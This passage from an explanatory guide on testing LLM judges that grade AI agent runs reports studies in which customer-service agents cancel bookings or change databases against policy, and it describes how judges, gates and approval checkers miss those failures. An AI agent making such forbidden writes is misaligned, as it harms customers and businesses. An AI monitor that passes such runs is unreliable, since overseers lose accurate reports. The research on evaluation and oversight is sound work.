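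*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used this kind of weighting to choose a judge. Two LLM judges assessed 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the study's authors labeled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing the verdicts. The author's labels matched those of the better judge, a DeepSeek model, in about three-fifths of the disputed cases. Weighted to represent all 3,000 responses, the agreement rate was 91.4%; without weighting, it would have been about 77%. Labeling every dispute is a good way to choose between judges, but finding failures that both judges miss requires labeling cases on which they agree.

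### When human raters disagree

Raters can disagree for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. Suppose a customer asks the shop to cancel "the lamp", and the agent cancels the lamp and the bulb that came with it. One rater fails the run, while the other passes it because they consider the bulb part of the lamp. The rubric is vague here, so the shop should add a rule about accessories and relabel any earlier runs it affects.

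If a rater passes the kettle run after reading only the messages, the rater has missed the order record and the rubric is fine. Pointing out the record should resolve the disagreement. If several raters overlook the same record, the shop should display it more prominently.

Some questions have no single answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a step in which an agent adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug. A judge could reasonably say that the step made progress or that it didn't. A majority vote would produce a label but hide the uncertainty. I would mark these runs as disputed and report the judge's results with and without them. If there are many, it is better to split the question, for example into whether the new function works and whether the rest of the program still works.

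Vague categories can make raters seem to disagree more than they do. Atla, a company that makes evaluation tools, reported in *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) that experts agreed closely on which steps contained errors but hardly agreed at all when they had to choose an error type from a fixed list. Their written descriptions were similar, though, and agreement was high again once Atla grouped the descriptions by meaning.

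Even perfect agreement between human raters doesn't prove that their labels are right, since two raters who read only the messages would both pass the kettle run. When the judge and the humans disagree, the judge is sometimes right. But a team that rechecks only the disagreements will bias the result, because every label it changes there makes the judge look better. It should also recheck a random sample of cases where the judge and the humans agreed, without telling the raters which cases are which.

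A single rater's standards can change too. Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models grade short outputs in which a model named and described well-known entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

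Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of their criteria by grading. They suspect that criteria never fully settle, because each new output can raise a question nobody had considered. Their evidence is limited, since each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and none of them graded agent runs. The meaning of *wrong item* is probably more stable than a standard for good descriptions, but the lamp and its bulb show that it can shift too.

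Later advice is to accommodate these changes rather than prevent them. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that rechecks earlier records whenever the reviewer finds a new pattern. This suits the first batch of runs, but the shop should finalize the rubric's wording before labeling the test runs. If a rater discovers a new problem during the test, the shop should note it for the next version and finish with the current one. Otherwise, labels made before and after the change will follow different standards.

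### Having people check the judge's critiques

Instead of labeling runs from scratch, people can read what the judge wrote and decide whether it is right. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had LLM judges go through the runs of customer-service and coding agents step by step, flag errors and explain them. Three data scientists then gave each critique one of three labels:

| Label | Critiques | Share |
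|---|---|---|
| Spot on | 555 | 49% |
| Right location, poor reasoning | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have flagged | 287 | 25% |

This method is faster because the reviewer starts from a claim about a specific step. Reviewing a customer-service run took about 20 minutes. The method also tests the judge's reasons, which matter to a developer repairing the agent. An ordinary comparison of verdicts would have counted the 289 critiques with poor reasoning as correct.

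The reviewers' labels can't show how many errors the judges missed, because reviewers saw only runs that at least one judge had flagged and assessed only the flagged steps. The labels therefore measure precision and not recall, as Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge, so a judge that flagged only a few obvious errors could get a perfect score.

All the judges worked on the same runs, which allows a limited comparison between them. The Qwen3 judge produced 148 spot-on critiques and GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort produced 250, so Qwen3 must have missed many errors that GPT-OSS-120B found. Qwen3 had a slightly lower share of unwarranted flags, at 13% compared with 16%. The number of errors that both judges missed is unknown.

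A fluent critique could also lead a reviewer to fail a step they would otherwise have passed. To test for this, the shop could have another person label some of the same steps without seeing the critiques.

Atla used a similar review of critiques but measured missed failures separately, using benchmark runs with known outcomes. Its simplest judge, which read the whole trace at once, caught only 55% of the failed runs. Atla tunes its judge to flag too much, because people can discard a false alarm later but will never see a step that the judge didn't flag. The shop doesn't have known outcomes, so it has to rely on its random sample of passed runs to measure missed failures.

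### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

Running a judge several times on the same traces shows whether its verdicts are repeatable, but not whether they are right. If the shop's judge is given only the customer's message and the agent's reply, it may wrongly pass the kettle run ten times out of ten. A majority vote would not correct this error, because voting removes only random variation.

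Ma, Feng and colleagues measured both their agent judge's consistency and its agreement with human raters. When they ran the judge again on the same runs, the results had a standard deviation of less than 1.3%. Yet in the test against human labels, the judge passed 34% of runs, while the human majority passed 44%. More repetitions would not have revealed this gap, because they would only have given a more precise estimate of the judge's wrong pass rate.

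Comparing one judge with another is slightly better, but two judges can share a blind spot. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats agreement between two automated evaluators as corroboration, not as a substitute for human validation. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the two judges agreed on 91.6% of responses, but when they erred, DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected.

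A repeatable judge with a known bias can still be useful for comparing two versions of an agent. In the same study, switching judges raised the scores by 4 to 15 points, but every significant effect stayed significant and kept its direction. The measured size of a difference is less reliable. If the shop's real failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, the rate measured by its judge would fall from 15% to about 9%, because the judge misses some failures and marks some successful runs as failures. Even the direction can be wrong if the new version fails in ways that are harder for the judge to detect, so the shop should have people label some runs from both versions.

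## How reliably LLM judges detect failures in agent runs

Published results for LLM judges on agent runs range from near-perfect agreement with people to one judge passing nine out of ten failed runs. Much of the difference seems to depend on what information the judge was given about the right answer.

### High agreement on prepared criteria

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results for an LLM judge. Its benchmark has 842 professional tasks, such as checking and repairing a bibliography, which agents carry out in isolated Linux environments. A language model drafted a checklist for each task, and two experts then split compound criteria into single checks and gave each one an explicit condition for passing. The criteria cover the finished files and the way the agent worked, such as whether it tested its result after making a change. The judge, GPT-5.5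 at a very high reasoning setting, is an agent that inspects the trace and the files.

The judge agreed with human verdicts on about 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90, across 50 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had attempted. A second run of the judge differed from the first on 3.3% of decisions, almost as often as either run differed from the human. The agreement rate and kappa together imply that about a quarter of the criteria failed. Even if every disagreement was a failure that the judge missed, it still caught about 85% of the failures, which is a rough lower limit on its recall.

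Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) obtained similar figures in *iPrefBench* for agents that operate a simulated iPhone. The fictional user leaves details out of each request, and the agent has to infer them from past activity or ask. In one task, the user wants to pay back a friend who covered both tickets for a show. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, sees the agent's actions and screenshots, as well as the missing details, which are the friend's name (Theo Nguyen) and the user's share ($85). On 100 runs, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria (a kappa of 0.89) and 97.0% of the whole-task verdicts. Only one person labeled each run, so the judge's agreement with people can't be compared with people's agreement with each other.

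*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that works from "grading notes", short sentences that each state one thing that should happen in a run, such as "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N". GPT-4.1 checks each note separately, several times, and the majority verdict counts. With an agent running on GPT-5, the judge's agreement with a human rater, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on airline tasks from τ²-Bench and 0.92 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as messages and reminders. Across all four agent models, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Each test covered only 27 to 42 notes, and Chong and colleagues counted cases where the human rater couldn't decide whether the agent had met a note as agreement, which raises the figures.

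These three judges answered narrow questions and were often given the answer. A note that names the reservation to cancel is a gold answer in words, so the judge only has to look for the matching tool call. Automating this check is useful because it saves a team from writing separate scoring code for every benchmark. But the shop has no such note for the customer who wanted her lamp order cancelled. Chong and colleagues also point out that their judge sees only the trace, so it can't detect that a database failed to change unless the trace shows it.

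### From single criteria to whole runs

A judge that is right on 96% of criteria can be wrong about many more runs. If it errs on 3.5% of criteria, and the errors are independent, a checklist of eight criteria will contain at least one wrong verdict in

$$1 - 0.965^8 \approx 25\%$$

of runs. One wrong verdict is enough to change the result when a run has to meet every criterion. On the criteria about how the agent worked, one run of the SkillForgeBench judge found that 26% of Opus 4.8's runs met them all, while the human verdicts gave 20%. The judge's other run matched the human figure exactly.

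Changing the judge model made a far bigger difference. Li, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same 50 tasks again. When Opus 4.8 had expert instructions, the average share of criteria its finished work met fell only from 82% to 78%, but the share of runs that met all of these criteria fell from 52% to 30%. The human verdicts had put that share at 54%. Sonnet 5.5 ranked the three agents it judged in the same order as GPT-5.5 did, so either judge could have been used to compare them, but Sonnet 5.5 greatly overestimated how often Opus 4.8 failed in these runs.

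In iPrefBench, however, agreement was slightly higher on whole tasks than on single criteria, probably because a failed task often fails several criteria at once, so one wrong verdict on a criterion doesn't change the verdict on the task. A team that acts on whole-run verdicts should therefore measure agreement on whole runs rather than infer it from agreement on single criteria.

### Judging without the answer

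AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark for judges of agent runs. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents for success, side effects and needless repetition, and the benchmark compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with the experts' labels. No judge did best on every web benchmark. According to Im, the fixed rules that came with those benchmarks counted fewer successes than the experts did.

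Web browsing has no policy document, however, and in customer service an agent can please the customer and still break the company's rules. To study this, Im collected 2,160 runs on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench, with agents running on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Four evaluators scored every run:

- Gold scoring is the benchmark's own check of the outcome.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls.
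- A second version of this judge also receives the policy document.
- The write rule compares expected with actual changes to the database.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs, but it agreed with gold scoring on only 56.2%. A judge that passed every run would have agreed on 53.4%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that gold scoring failed, and it failed only 17 of the rest. These counts give a kappa of about 0.07. The high repeatability and the poor agreement both result from the judge passing about 96% of all runs. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that many passes would match roughly 90% of the time by chance.

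Gold answers can be wrong, so Im and a colleague also labeled 120 of the runs by hand. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. They could see the policy, the conversation and the database changes, but not the gold answers or any evaluator's verdict. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs.

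In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a forbidden write, meaning it changed the database when it should have made no changes. The airline agent that cancelled a reservation against the policy is a typical case. The judge passed all 11 runs, whether or not it was given the policy document.

One possible excuse was that the judge hadn't seen everything. Im's program had shortened long tool results and removed the middle of long conversations, which affected 57 of the 120 runs. With the full text, the judge still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden writes without the policy and all 11 with it. Im then gave the full text to two stronger models:

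| Evaluator | Failed tasks caught (recall) | Sound runs failed (false-alarm rate) | Forbidden writes caught, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 9% | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 21% | 8% | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 23% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 100% | 74% | 11 | 40 |
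| Write rule | 50% | 3% | 11 | 2 |
| Gold scoring | 84% | 20% | 11 | 9 |

The recall and false-alarm columns use the human labels for the first question, whether the agent handled the request correctly. Im gives both kinds of error as shares of all runs. The rates here come from dividing those shares by the weighted shares of failed and sound runs (43% and 57%). The fully correct runs are those that the human raters passed on all three questions.

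The older models are so lenient that they are nearly useless as failure detectors. GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, is much better and costs only about three cents per run for two verdicts. It errs in both directions, passing some failed runs and failing some successful ones, so the overall failure rate estimated from its verdicts is less biased. However, it still passed more than half of the forbidden writes.

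### Too lenient and too strict

Adding the policy document had almost no effect on the two GPT-4.1 models, but it made Sol flag every failed task and also 40 of the 55 runs that were correct in every respect. If 5% of a service's runs failed and Sol's error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of the runs it flagged would be real failures, compared with 5% of runs picked at random.

Im didn't test why the policy had this effect. One possible reason is that the judge applied a stricter standard than the human raters, who had agreed to count a run as compliant if the final state obeyed the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A judge that checks the policy clause by clause may fail a run for any breach. Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data in the airline tasks, even though the final state was right.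 That rate seems too low to account for 40 fail verdicts on 55 correct runs, so many of those verdicts were probably wrong.

A rubric can at least state which breaches should fail a run. The shop might want to fail an agent that cancels a made-to-order rug, but not one that reads the rules after looking up the order instead of before. If the judge receives the whole rulebook without such guidance, its strictness will depend on its underlying model, and a model update could suddenly change the reported failure rate.

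A checker can also be too strict because it lacks evidence. In some of Im's runs, a checker model had to approve every database change in advance. It received only the last 20 messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. In one retail run, the customer's order status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so it was cut off. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. In another run, long tool results had shrunk the window to eight messages, which no longer included the customer's proof of identity.

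Overall, the approval steps did not significantly reduce forbidden writes, which occurred in 11.1% of the runs without them. In two runs, the agent never made the required change, but the LLM judge read polite conversations and passed both. The program that prepared the runs for the human raters had a similar defect, which an audit caught before labeling began. It is therefore worth reading a few of the judge's inputs in full before replacing the model or rewriting the prompt.

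### What the write rule can and can't catch

The write rule beats every judge on forbidden writes without calling a model, but this is true almost by definition. Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the human raters found the decision about the database wrong and the agent had made a change that the benchmark did not expect. The rule flags every such change, so it could hardly miss a forbidden write.

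A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which the raters found the decision about the database wrong. The rule caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden writes and 13 runs in which the agent failed to make a required change. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The cancelled kettle is an error of this kind. Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53 but also raised more false alarms.

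The rule and the judge check different things, so using both should catch more failures than using either alone. Im recommends running them side by side but did not measure the combination.

The rule is also hard to transfer to a live service, because the type of request often doesn't determine whether the agent should make a change. When a customer asks to cancel an order, the agent should do so only if the parcel is still in the warehouse. The shop would have to write that condition into the rule, and an airline with many fare classes and exceptions would have to include a good part of its policy.

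### When people can't agree on compliance

The two raters in Im's study agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, with a kappa of 0.69. Kappa was 0.48 on whether the agent had been right to change the database and 0.32 on whether it had complied with the policy. The raters met to clarify what compliance meant, then independently labeled the runs for compliance again. Raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa stayed about the same, at 0.31, because both raters now passed more runs. They settled the remaining disagreements in discussion.

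No evaluator did well on this question. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the final labels for 69% of the runs, and all four original evaluators scored slightly below that. Sol with the policy scored only 46%. Two careful people with the same document often reached different answers, so the scores reflect the difficulty of the question as much as the quality of the judges. Im draws no conclusion about which evaluator is best at it.

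The other findings are better supported. The results for task correctness and database changes held up when Im used only the labels both raters had agreed on before any discussion. However, the reference labels come from the paper's author and a colleague at the same company. All the judges were OpenAI models, and newer judges may do better.

For a company that needs to check compliance, Im proposes turning each clause of the policy into a condition that a program or a judge can check against specific events in the trace. This is easy for the shop's rule that made-to-order goods can't be cancelled. People should probably decide cases under a clause that tells the agent to be "reasonable" about late returns, because that is hard to turn into such a condition.

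### An ordering agent with a judge nobody listened to

The studies so far compare judges with human labels on finished benchmark runs. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a judge built into a commercial agent that takes orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. Customers can ask about the menu, change their cart and mention allergies, and the agent should place an order only after they have clearly confirmed it.

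A program generated the conversations by combining a scenario, a language and a length of five to nine customer turns, and it was designed to favor complicated situations such as large groups and cancellations. The judge gave each conversation a pass or a fail for understanding the customer's intent, for matching the brand's tone and for personalization. It could also note a suspected bug. A human analyst read the full conversations and tool calls and recorded recurring problems.

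In one batch, the analyst found nine recurring problems, of which the system had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the release gate, an automatic check that can block a new version of the agent, flagged none of the conversations. These results are not independent, because the round numbers show that the first batch is part of the second. The two catches probably came from the judge's low scores, which the system logs separately, since the gate flagged nothing in the larger batch.

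The zero doesn't measure what the judge can detect, because the gate never read the judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues found in the code that the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note on 125, and the gate passed every one. In an older set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. Formulas for correcting failure rates can't help with a gate like this, because they need at least some failures to start from.

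The rubric had lost information even before that point. Of the 125 notes, 114 concerned the cart's contents or the handling of confirmations, and the rubric had no category for either. The judge scored 113 of those 114 as problems with the brand's tone, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agent needed to be friendlier. Across all batches, the rubric couldn't express half of the 30 recurring problems that people found, such as losing track of the order or ignoring an allergy.

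Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its observations. It is well established that the system discarded them, but less certain that the judge detected real defects, because the researchers sorted its notes by keyword without checking whether each one was right. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations. When two people labeled a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). Each missed some defects that the other found, but the gap between their rates and the judge's 57% is so large that many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms. Connecting the notes to the release gate without testing them first could block most releases.

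### Errors that span several turns

Zhang and colleagues also argue that judges are worst at defects that no single reply reveals. Their examples differ in how much of the conversation a judge has to compare:

| Defect | What the judge has to compare |
|---|---|
| The agent invents a statistic or answers in the wrong language | The reply and the customer's last message |
| The cart contains an item that the customer never ordered | The cart before and after the turn, and the request |
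| The agent places an order without a clear confirmation, or ignores one | The agent's proposal, the customer's answer and the tool calls |
| The customer asks about caffeine twice and then says "confirm my order", and the agent no longer knows which order she means | Several earlier turns |

In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in her cart, says she has just realized she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that reads only the agent's last reply may see just a courteous confirmation. To detect the danger, it has to take the allergy into account and check the cart for dairy.

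The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's performance on each kind of defect in words, from "medium" to almost none, and give no counts. Their bug notes are evidence against it, since most concerned confirmations, which their table lists among the defects the judge hardly ever catches.

Zhang and colleagues propose showing the judge how the cart, the open proposal and the known allergies changed from turn to turn, and adding rubric categories that cover them. They have not tested either change. They expect that new categories alone would improve the labels but would not help the judge find many more of the defects that span several turns.

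LLM judges also struggle to find errors in runs that end with a correct answer. Im cites a study by Mohammadi (2026) in which judges found only 45% of the defects in such runs. This matters more for diagnosing failures than for detecting them.

### Position, length and self-preference

Research on LLM judges of text answers has described biases toward the first of two answers (position bias), the longer answer, or text from the judge's own model family. It is unclear how far these biases carry over to agent runs. Position bias, at least in this form, arises only when a judge compares two candidates, so it could distort a comparison between an old and a new version of the shop's agent, but not a pass/fail verdict on a single run.

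*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a way to measure such biases on agent runs without human labels. A program takes a correct run and damages it, for example by changing an argument, swapping a tool, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist or cutting the run off halfway. The judge compares the damaged run with the original, once in each order. The original is better by construction, so any preference for the damaged run is a mistake. A preference that changes with the order indicates position bias. To test for length bias, the program adds redundant steps, so that the worse run is also the longer one.

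KC reports measurements only for text answers, judged by one small model, so it is still unclear how strong these biases are on agent runs. The shop could easily adopt the method, but damaged runs can be easier to judge than real failures. If the agent looked up order 4417 and a program changes the number in the cancellation call to 4471, the judge can catch the error by noticing that the two numbers differ. In the real run, the agent used 4471 consistently, so the judge has to notice the mismatch between a kettle and a lamp.

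Two of the studies above offer limited evidence about self-preference on agent runs. In SkillForgeBench, the second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged both Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, a model from another company. Compared with GPT-5.5's verdicts, Opus's lead over GLM-5.2 shrank on three of the six scores, stayed the same on two and grew on one, so there is no sign that Sonnet favored Opus. In the grading-notes study, kappa was lowest on each benchmark when GPT-4.1 judged an agent that also ran on GPT-4.1, at 0.71 and 0.60. That could reflect self-preference, but the tests covered only 37 and 40 notes, and kappa doesn't show whether the disagreements were in the agent's favor. A team can avoid possible self-preference by using a judge from a different model family, provided that it tests that judge just as carefully.

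### Why the results differ so much

The grading-notes study and Im's study used the same judge model, GPT-4.1, on tasks from the same benchmark. The judge agreed with people on the airline tasks at kappas of 0.71 to 0.93 when it had notes stating what should happen. In Im's sample, where it had no such notes, it caught 23% of the failed tasks, and its kappa for task correctness works out at about 0.15. The model was the same, so the judge's ability can't explain the gap. The most obvious difference is the prepared answers, though the studies also differ in other ways, including the agents, the mix of tasks and whether the judge assessed one note or a whole run. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma and colleagues, 2026), which Im cites, also suggests that prepared answers help. Its judges' agreement with the reference labels fell 1.5 times as fast when they had no gold answer.

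A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of failure. Chong and colleagues wrote their ToolSandbox notes only for events that must happen and left out the benchmark's list of events that must not. A judge can confirm an expected call by finding it in the trace, but to catch a forbidden write, it has to work out that a call should never have happened even though it succeeded and the customer said thank you. High agreement on required events is therefore no evidence that a judge can catch forbidden ones.

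A stronger model and better evidence help too. Sol caught three times as many failed tasks as GPT-4.1 from the same transcripts. The SkillForgeBench judge could open the finished files, and the iPrefBench judge received a screenshot of every step, while Im's judges had only the text of the conversation and the tool calls. None of these studies varied the criteria, the evidence and the model separately on the same runs, so how much each contributes is unknown.

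The shop's judge for *wrong item* falls between the two groups. Its question is narrow and has a written condition for failing, as in the favorable studies. But it can't be given the correct order, 4417, in advance, so it has to infer it from the customer's message and the order records. No result above measures this combination directly. The judge will probably do better than the small model that had a vague question and 11% recall, but a kappa of 0.90, which comes from a benchmark with prepared answers, is too optimistic an estimate. The shop will have to test the judge on its own labeled runs, which should include cancellations that the agent ought to have refused.

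## Running evaluators on live traffic

On live traffic, unlike on a test set, the shop doesn't know which runs failed, only which ones its judge flagged. A flag may also now wake an engineer or stop a release. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 runs a day and the judge has the same recall (60%) and false-alarm rate (3.75%) as it did on the 100 labeled runs.

### Choosing which runs to judge and which to read

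Judging every run is often affordable. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of judging 73 failed benchmark runs at June 2026 prices. The last column scales their figures to a day of the shop's traffic. The shop's runs are shorter, so they would probably cost less to judge.

| Method | 73 runs | 10,000 runs |
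|---|---|---|
| AgentRx, with several calls to GPT-5-mini per run | $2.46 | $337 |
| One call to GPT-5-mini per run | $0.42 | $57 |
| One call to DeepSeek-v4-flash per run | $0.11 | $15 |

To use only one call, Phan and colleagues first shorten each trace to at most 50,000 characters. Their program trims steps that look normal before it trims steps that match a rule for warnings or errors. This could make silent failures harder to detect, because the evidence for them is often in a normal-looking step. In the shop run, for example, the word "kettle" appears only in the result of a successful lookup.

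A team could save more by judging only the runs that fixed rules flag, but it would miss many failures. In the same study, rules alone flagged 57% of the failed runs on one benchmark and 31% on the other, a set of customer-service tasks. The LLM judges flagged between 72% and 100%. But all 73 runs had failed, so the study could not measure false alarms, and a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Huawei, where the researchers work, now judges all the traffic of an internal agent that investigates cloud incidents, which is hundreds of runs a day. Nobody has labeled those runs yet, so the judge's accuracy on them is unknown.

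Human reading time is scarcer than model calls, so teams have to choose carefully which runs people read. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* describes the bias of each sampling method. Selecting runs by negative feedback misses problems that users don't report. Extreme values, such as very slow runs, may have nothing to do with quality. A classifier favors the kinds of problems it can already detect. The guide therefore advises including some random runs in every batch.

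The shop might read 150 runs a day: 50 that the judge flagged, 50 that moved money or cancelled something, and 50 chosen at random. If 1% of runs fail, the random sample will contain about 15 failures a month, including about six that the judge passed. People who read only flagged runs would never see those six or learn of a new type of failure that the rubric doesn't cover. The shop therefore has to keep reading a random sample for as long as the agent runs.

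As in testing, the shop has to record how it chose each run so it can weight the results. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a live system for sorting content by quality, warns that evaluation can become biased without this record.

### From flagged runs to a failure rate

The share of runs that the judge flags is not the share that fail. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the recall and $s$ the specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share $r$ of the failures and a share $1-s$ of the sound runs, so the flagged rate $q$ is

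$$q = r\theta + (1-s)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, the formula that Lee and colleagues adapted for LLM judges:

$$\theta = \frac{q + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

The correction assumes that the judge flags failed runs at a higher rate than sound runs, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

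The shop's judge has a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.9625. If it flags 9% of runs, the estimated failure rate is 0.0525 / 0.5625, or 9.3%. The two rates are close only because the judge's missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. Of 10,000 runs, about 933 failed, and the judge flagged 560 of them along with 340 sound runs.

If the judge flags 3% of runs, the estimated failure rate is −1.3%, which is impossible. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 3.75% should flag about 3.75% of runs even when nothing fails, and with 10,000 runs, chance alone would hardly ever lower that to 3%. The false-alarm rate on live traffic must therefore be lower than the shop thought, which is quite possible because the interval for the 3.75% reaches down to about 1%. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, flagging 3% of runs would imply that 3.4% fail, so replacing the negative estimate with zero would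 be a mistake. The shop needs to label more sound runs.

A judge that suddenly flags nothing is probably broken. Even if none of 10,000 runs failed, the shop's judge should still raise about 375 false alarms, so a day without flags more likely means that the traces no longer reach it. A simple precaution is to test the judge every day on a few failed runs that it caught reliably in testing, and to raise an alarm if it passes them.

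Other evaluators flag nothing because they aren't built to detect the failures that occur, as when the ordering agent's release gate flagged none of 100 conversations. Measured recall and the false-alarm rate are then both zero, so the correction formula becomes 0/0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate can't be estimated from such a gate without separate human labels. They also show that the correction is imprecise when an evaluator flags some runs but has low recall. If a gate flags 10% of runs as failures, with recall between 18% and 22% and specificity between 95% and 100%, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

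### Combining many verdicts with few labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. But if people label a random sample of live runs, the labels also show directly how many runs fail. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, which uses this information too. Its tuned version starts from the human failure rate and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

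$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(q - q_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate among the labeled runs, $q_{\text{lab}}$ is the fraction of those runs that the judge flags, and $q$ is the fraction it flags in the unlabeled traffic. The judge's verdicts have no effect when $\lambda = 0$, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain version of the method. The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how well the verdicts predict the labels.

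Suppose the shop's 100 labeled runs were a random sample of its traffic. People failed 20% of them and the judge flagged 15%. On 10,000 further runs, the judge flags 13%. The labeled sample seems to have contained slightly more trouble than usual, so the estimate should be a little below 20%. The variance formulas in the paper give these results:

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
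| Human labels alone | 20.0% | ±7.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 16.4% | ±9.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 18.0% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned ($\lambda$ = 0.7) | 18.6% | ±6.1 points |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. The tuned method is the most precise, but the gain is modest. The shop would need about 165 human labels to get the same margin of error without the judge, so the 10,000 verdicts save it from collecting roughly 65 more labels.

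Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the prediction-powered estimate is never less precise than the Rogan–Gladen one if the labeled runs are a random sample of the same traffic. They tested the methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, too wide to be useful, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given slightly narrower intervals, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges were only somewhat better than guessing, and using them seems not to have made the estimate more precise.

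A team may not need the exact failure rate, only evidence that it is below some limit $\alpha$. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It first calculates the flagged rate that one would expect exactly at the limit, $q_\alpha = a + (r-a)\alpha$, where $a$ is the false-alarm rate. Then it subtracts a safety margin:

$$c = q_\alpha - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{q_\alpha(1-q_\alpha)}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0}}$$

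The team has $n$ judge verdicts and a labeled set of $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ sound runs. If the judge flags less than $c$, the team concludes that the failure rate is below the limit. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has roughly a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

For a limit of 10%, the shop's judge would flag an expected 9.4% of runs, but the margin lowers the threshold to 5.7%. Almost all of the margin comes from having only 100 human labels, so increasing the verdicts from 10,000 to a million would hardly change it.

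Feng and colleagues also derive how good a judge has to be before this test beats one based on the human labels alone. The shop's judge isn't good enough, since at a failure rate near 10% it would need a recall of about 80% with its present false-alarm rate. At a failure rate near 1%, even a judge that caught every failure would need a false-alarm rate below 1%. The test is therefore poorly suited to rare failures, and they add that its approximations may also be less precise there. Prediction-powered tests usually did better in their experiments, which used toxic comments and harmful answers rather than agent runs. Their own method has the advantage of showing how each of the judge's error rates affects the result.

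The shop should base any published failure rate on the random sample labeled by humans. The judge's verdicts can narrow the margin of error somewhat, and they cover days and product groups with too few human labels.

### When the traffic, the agent or the judge changes

These methods all depend on past labels. If only the failure rate changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works with the old labels, because recall and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of current traffic. Chen and colleagues leave changing traffic to later work.

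In practice, a judge's recall seldom stays the same, because it is an average over types of failure, and the mix of failures changes. If the judge is good at detecting wrong products but bad at detecting wrong return periods, its recall will fall in January, when customers return presents and wrong return periods make up a larger share of the failures.

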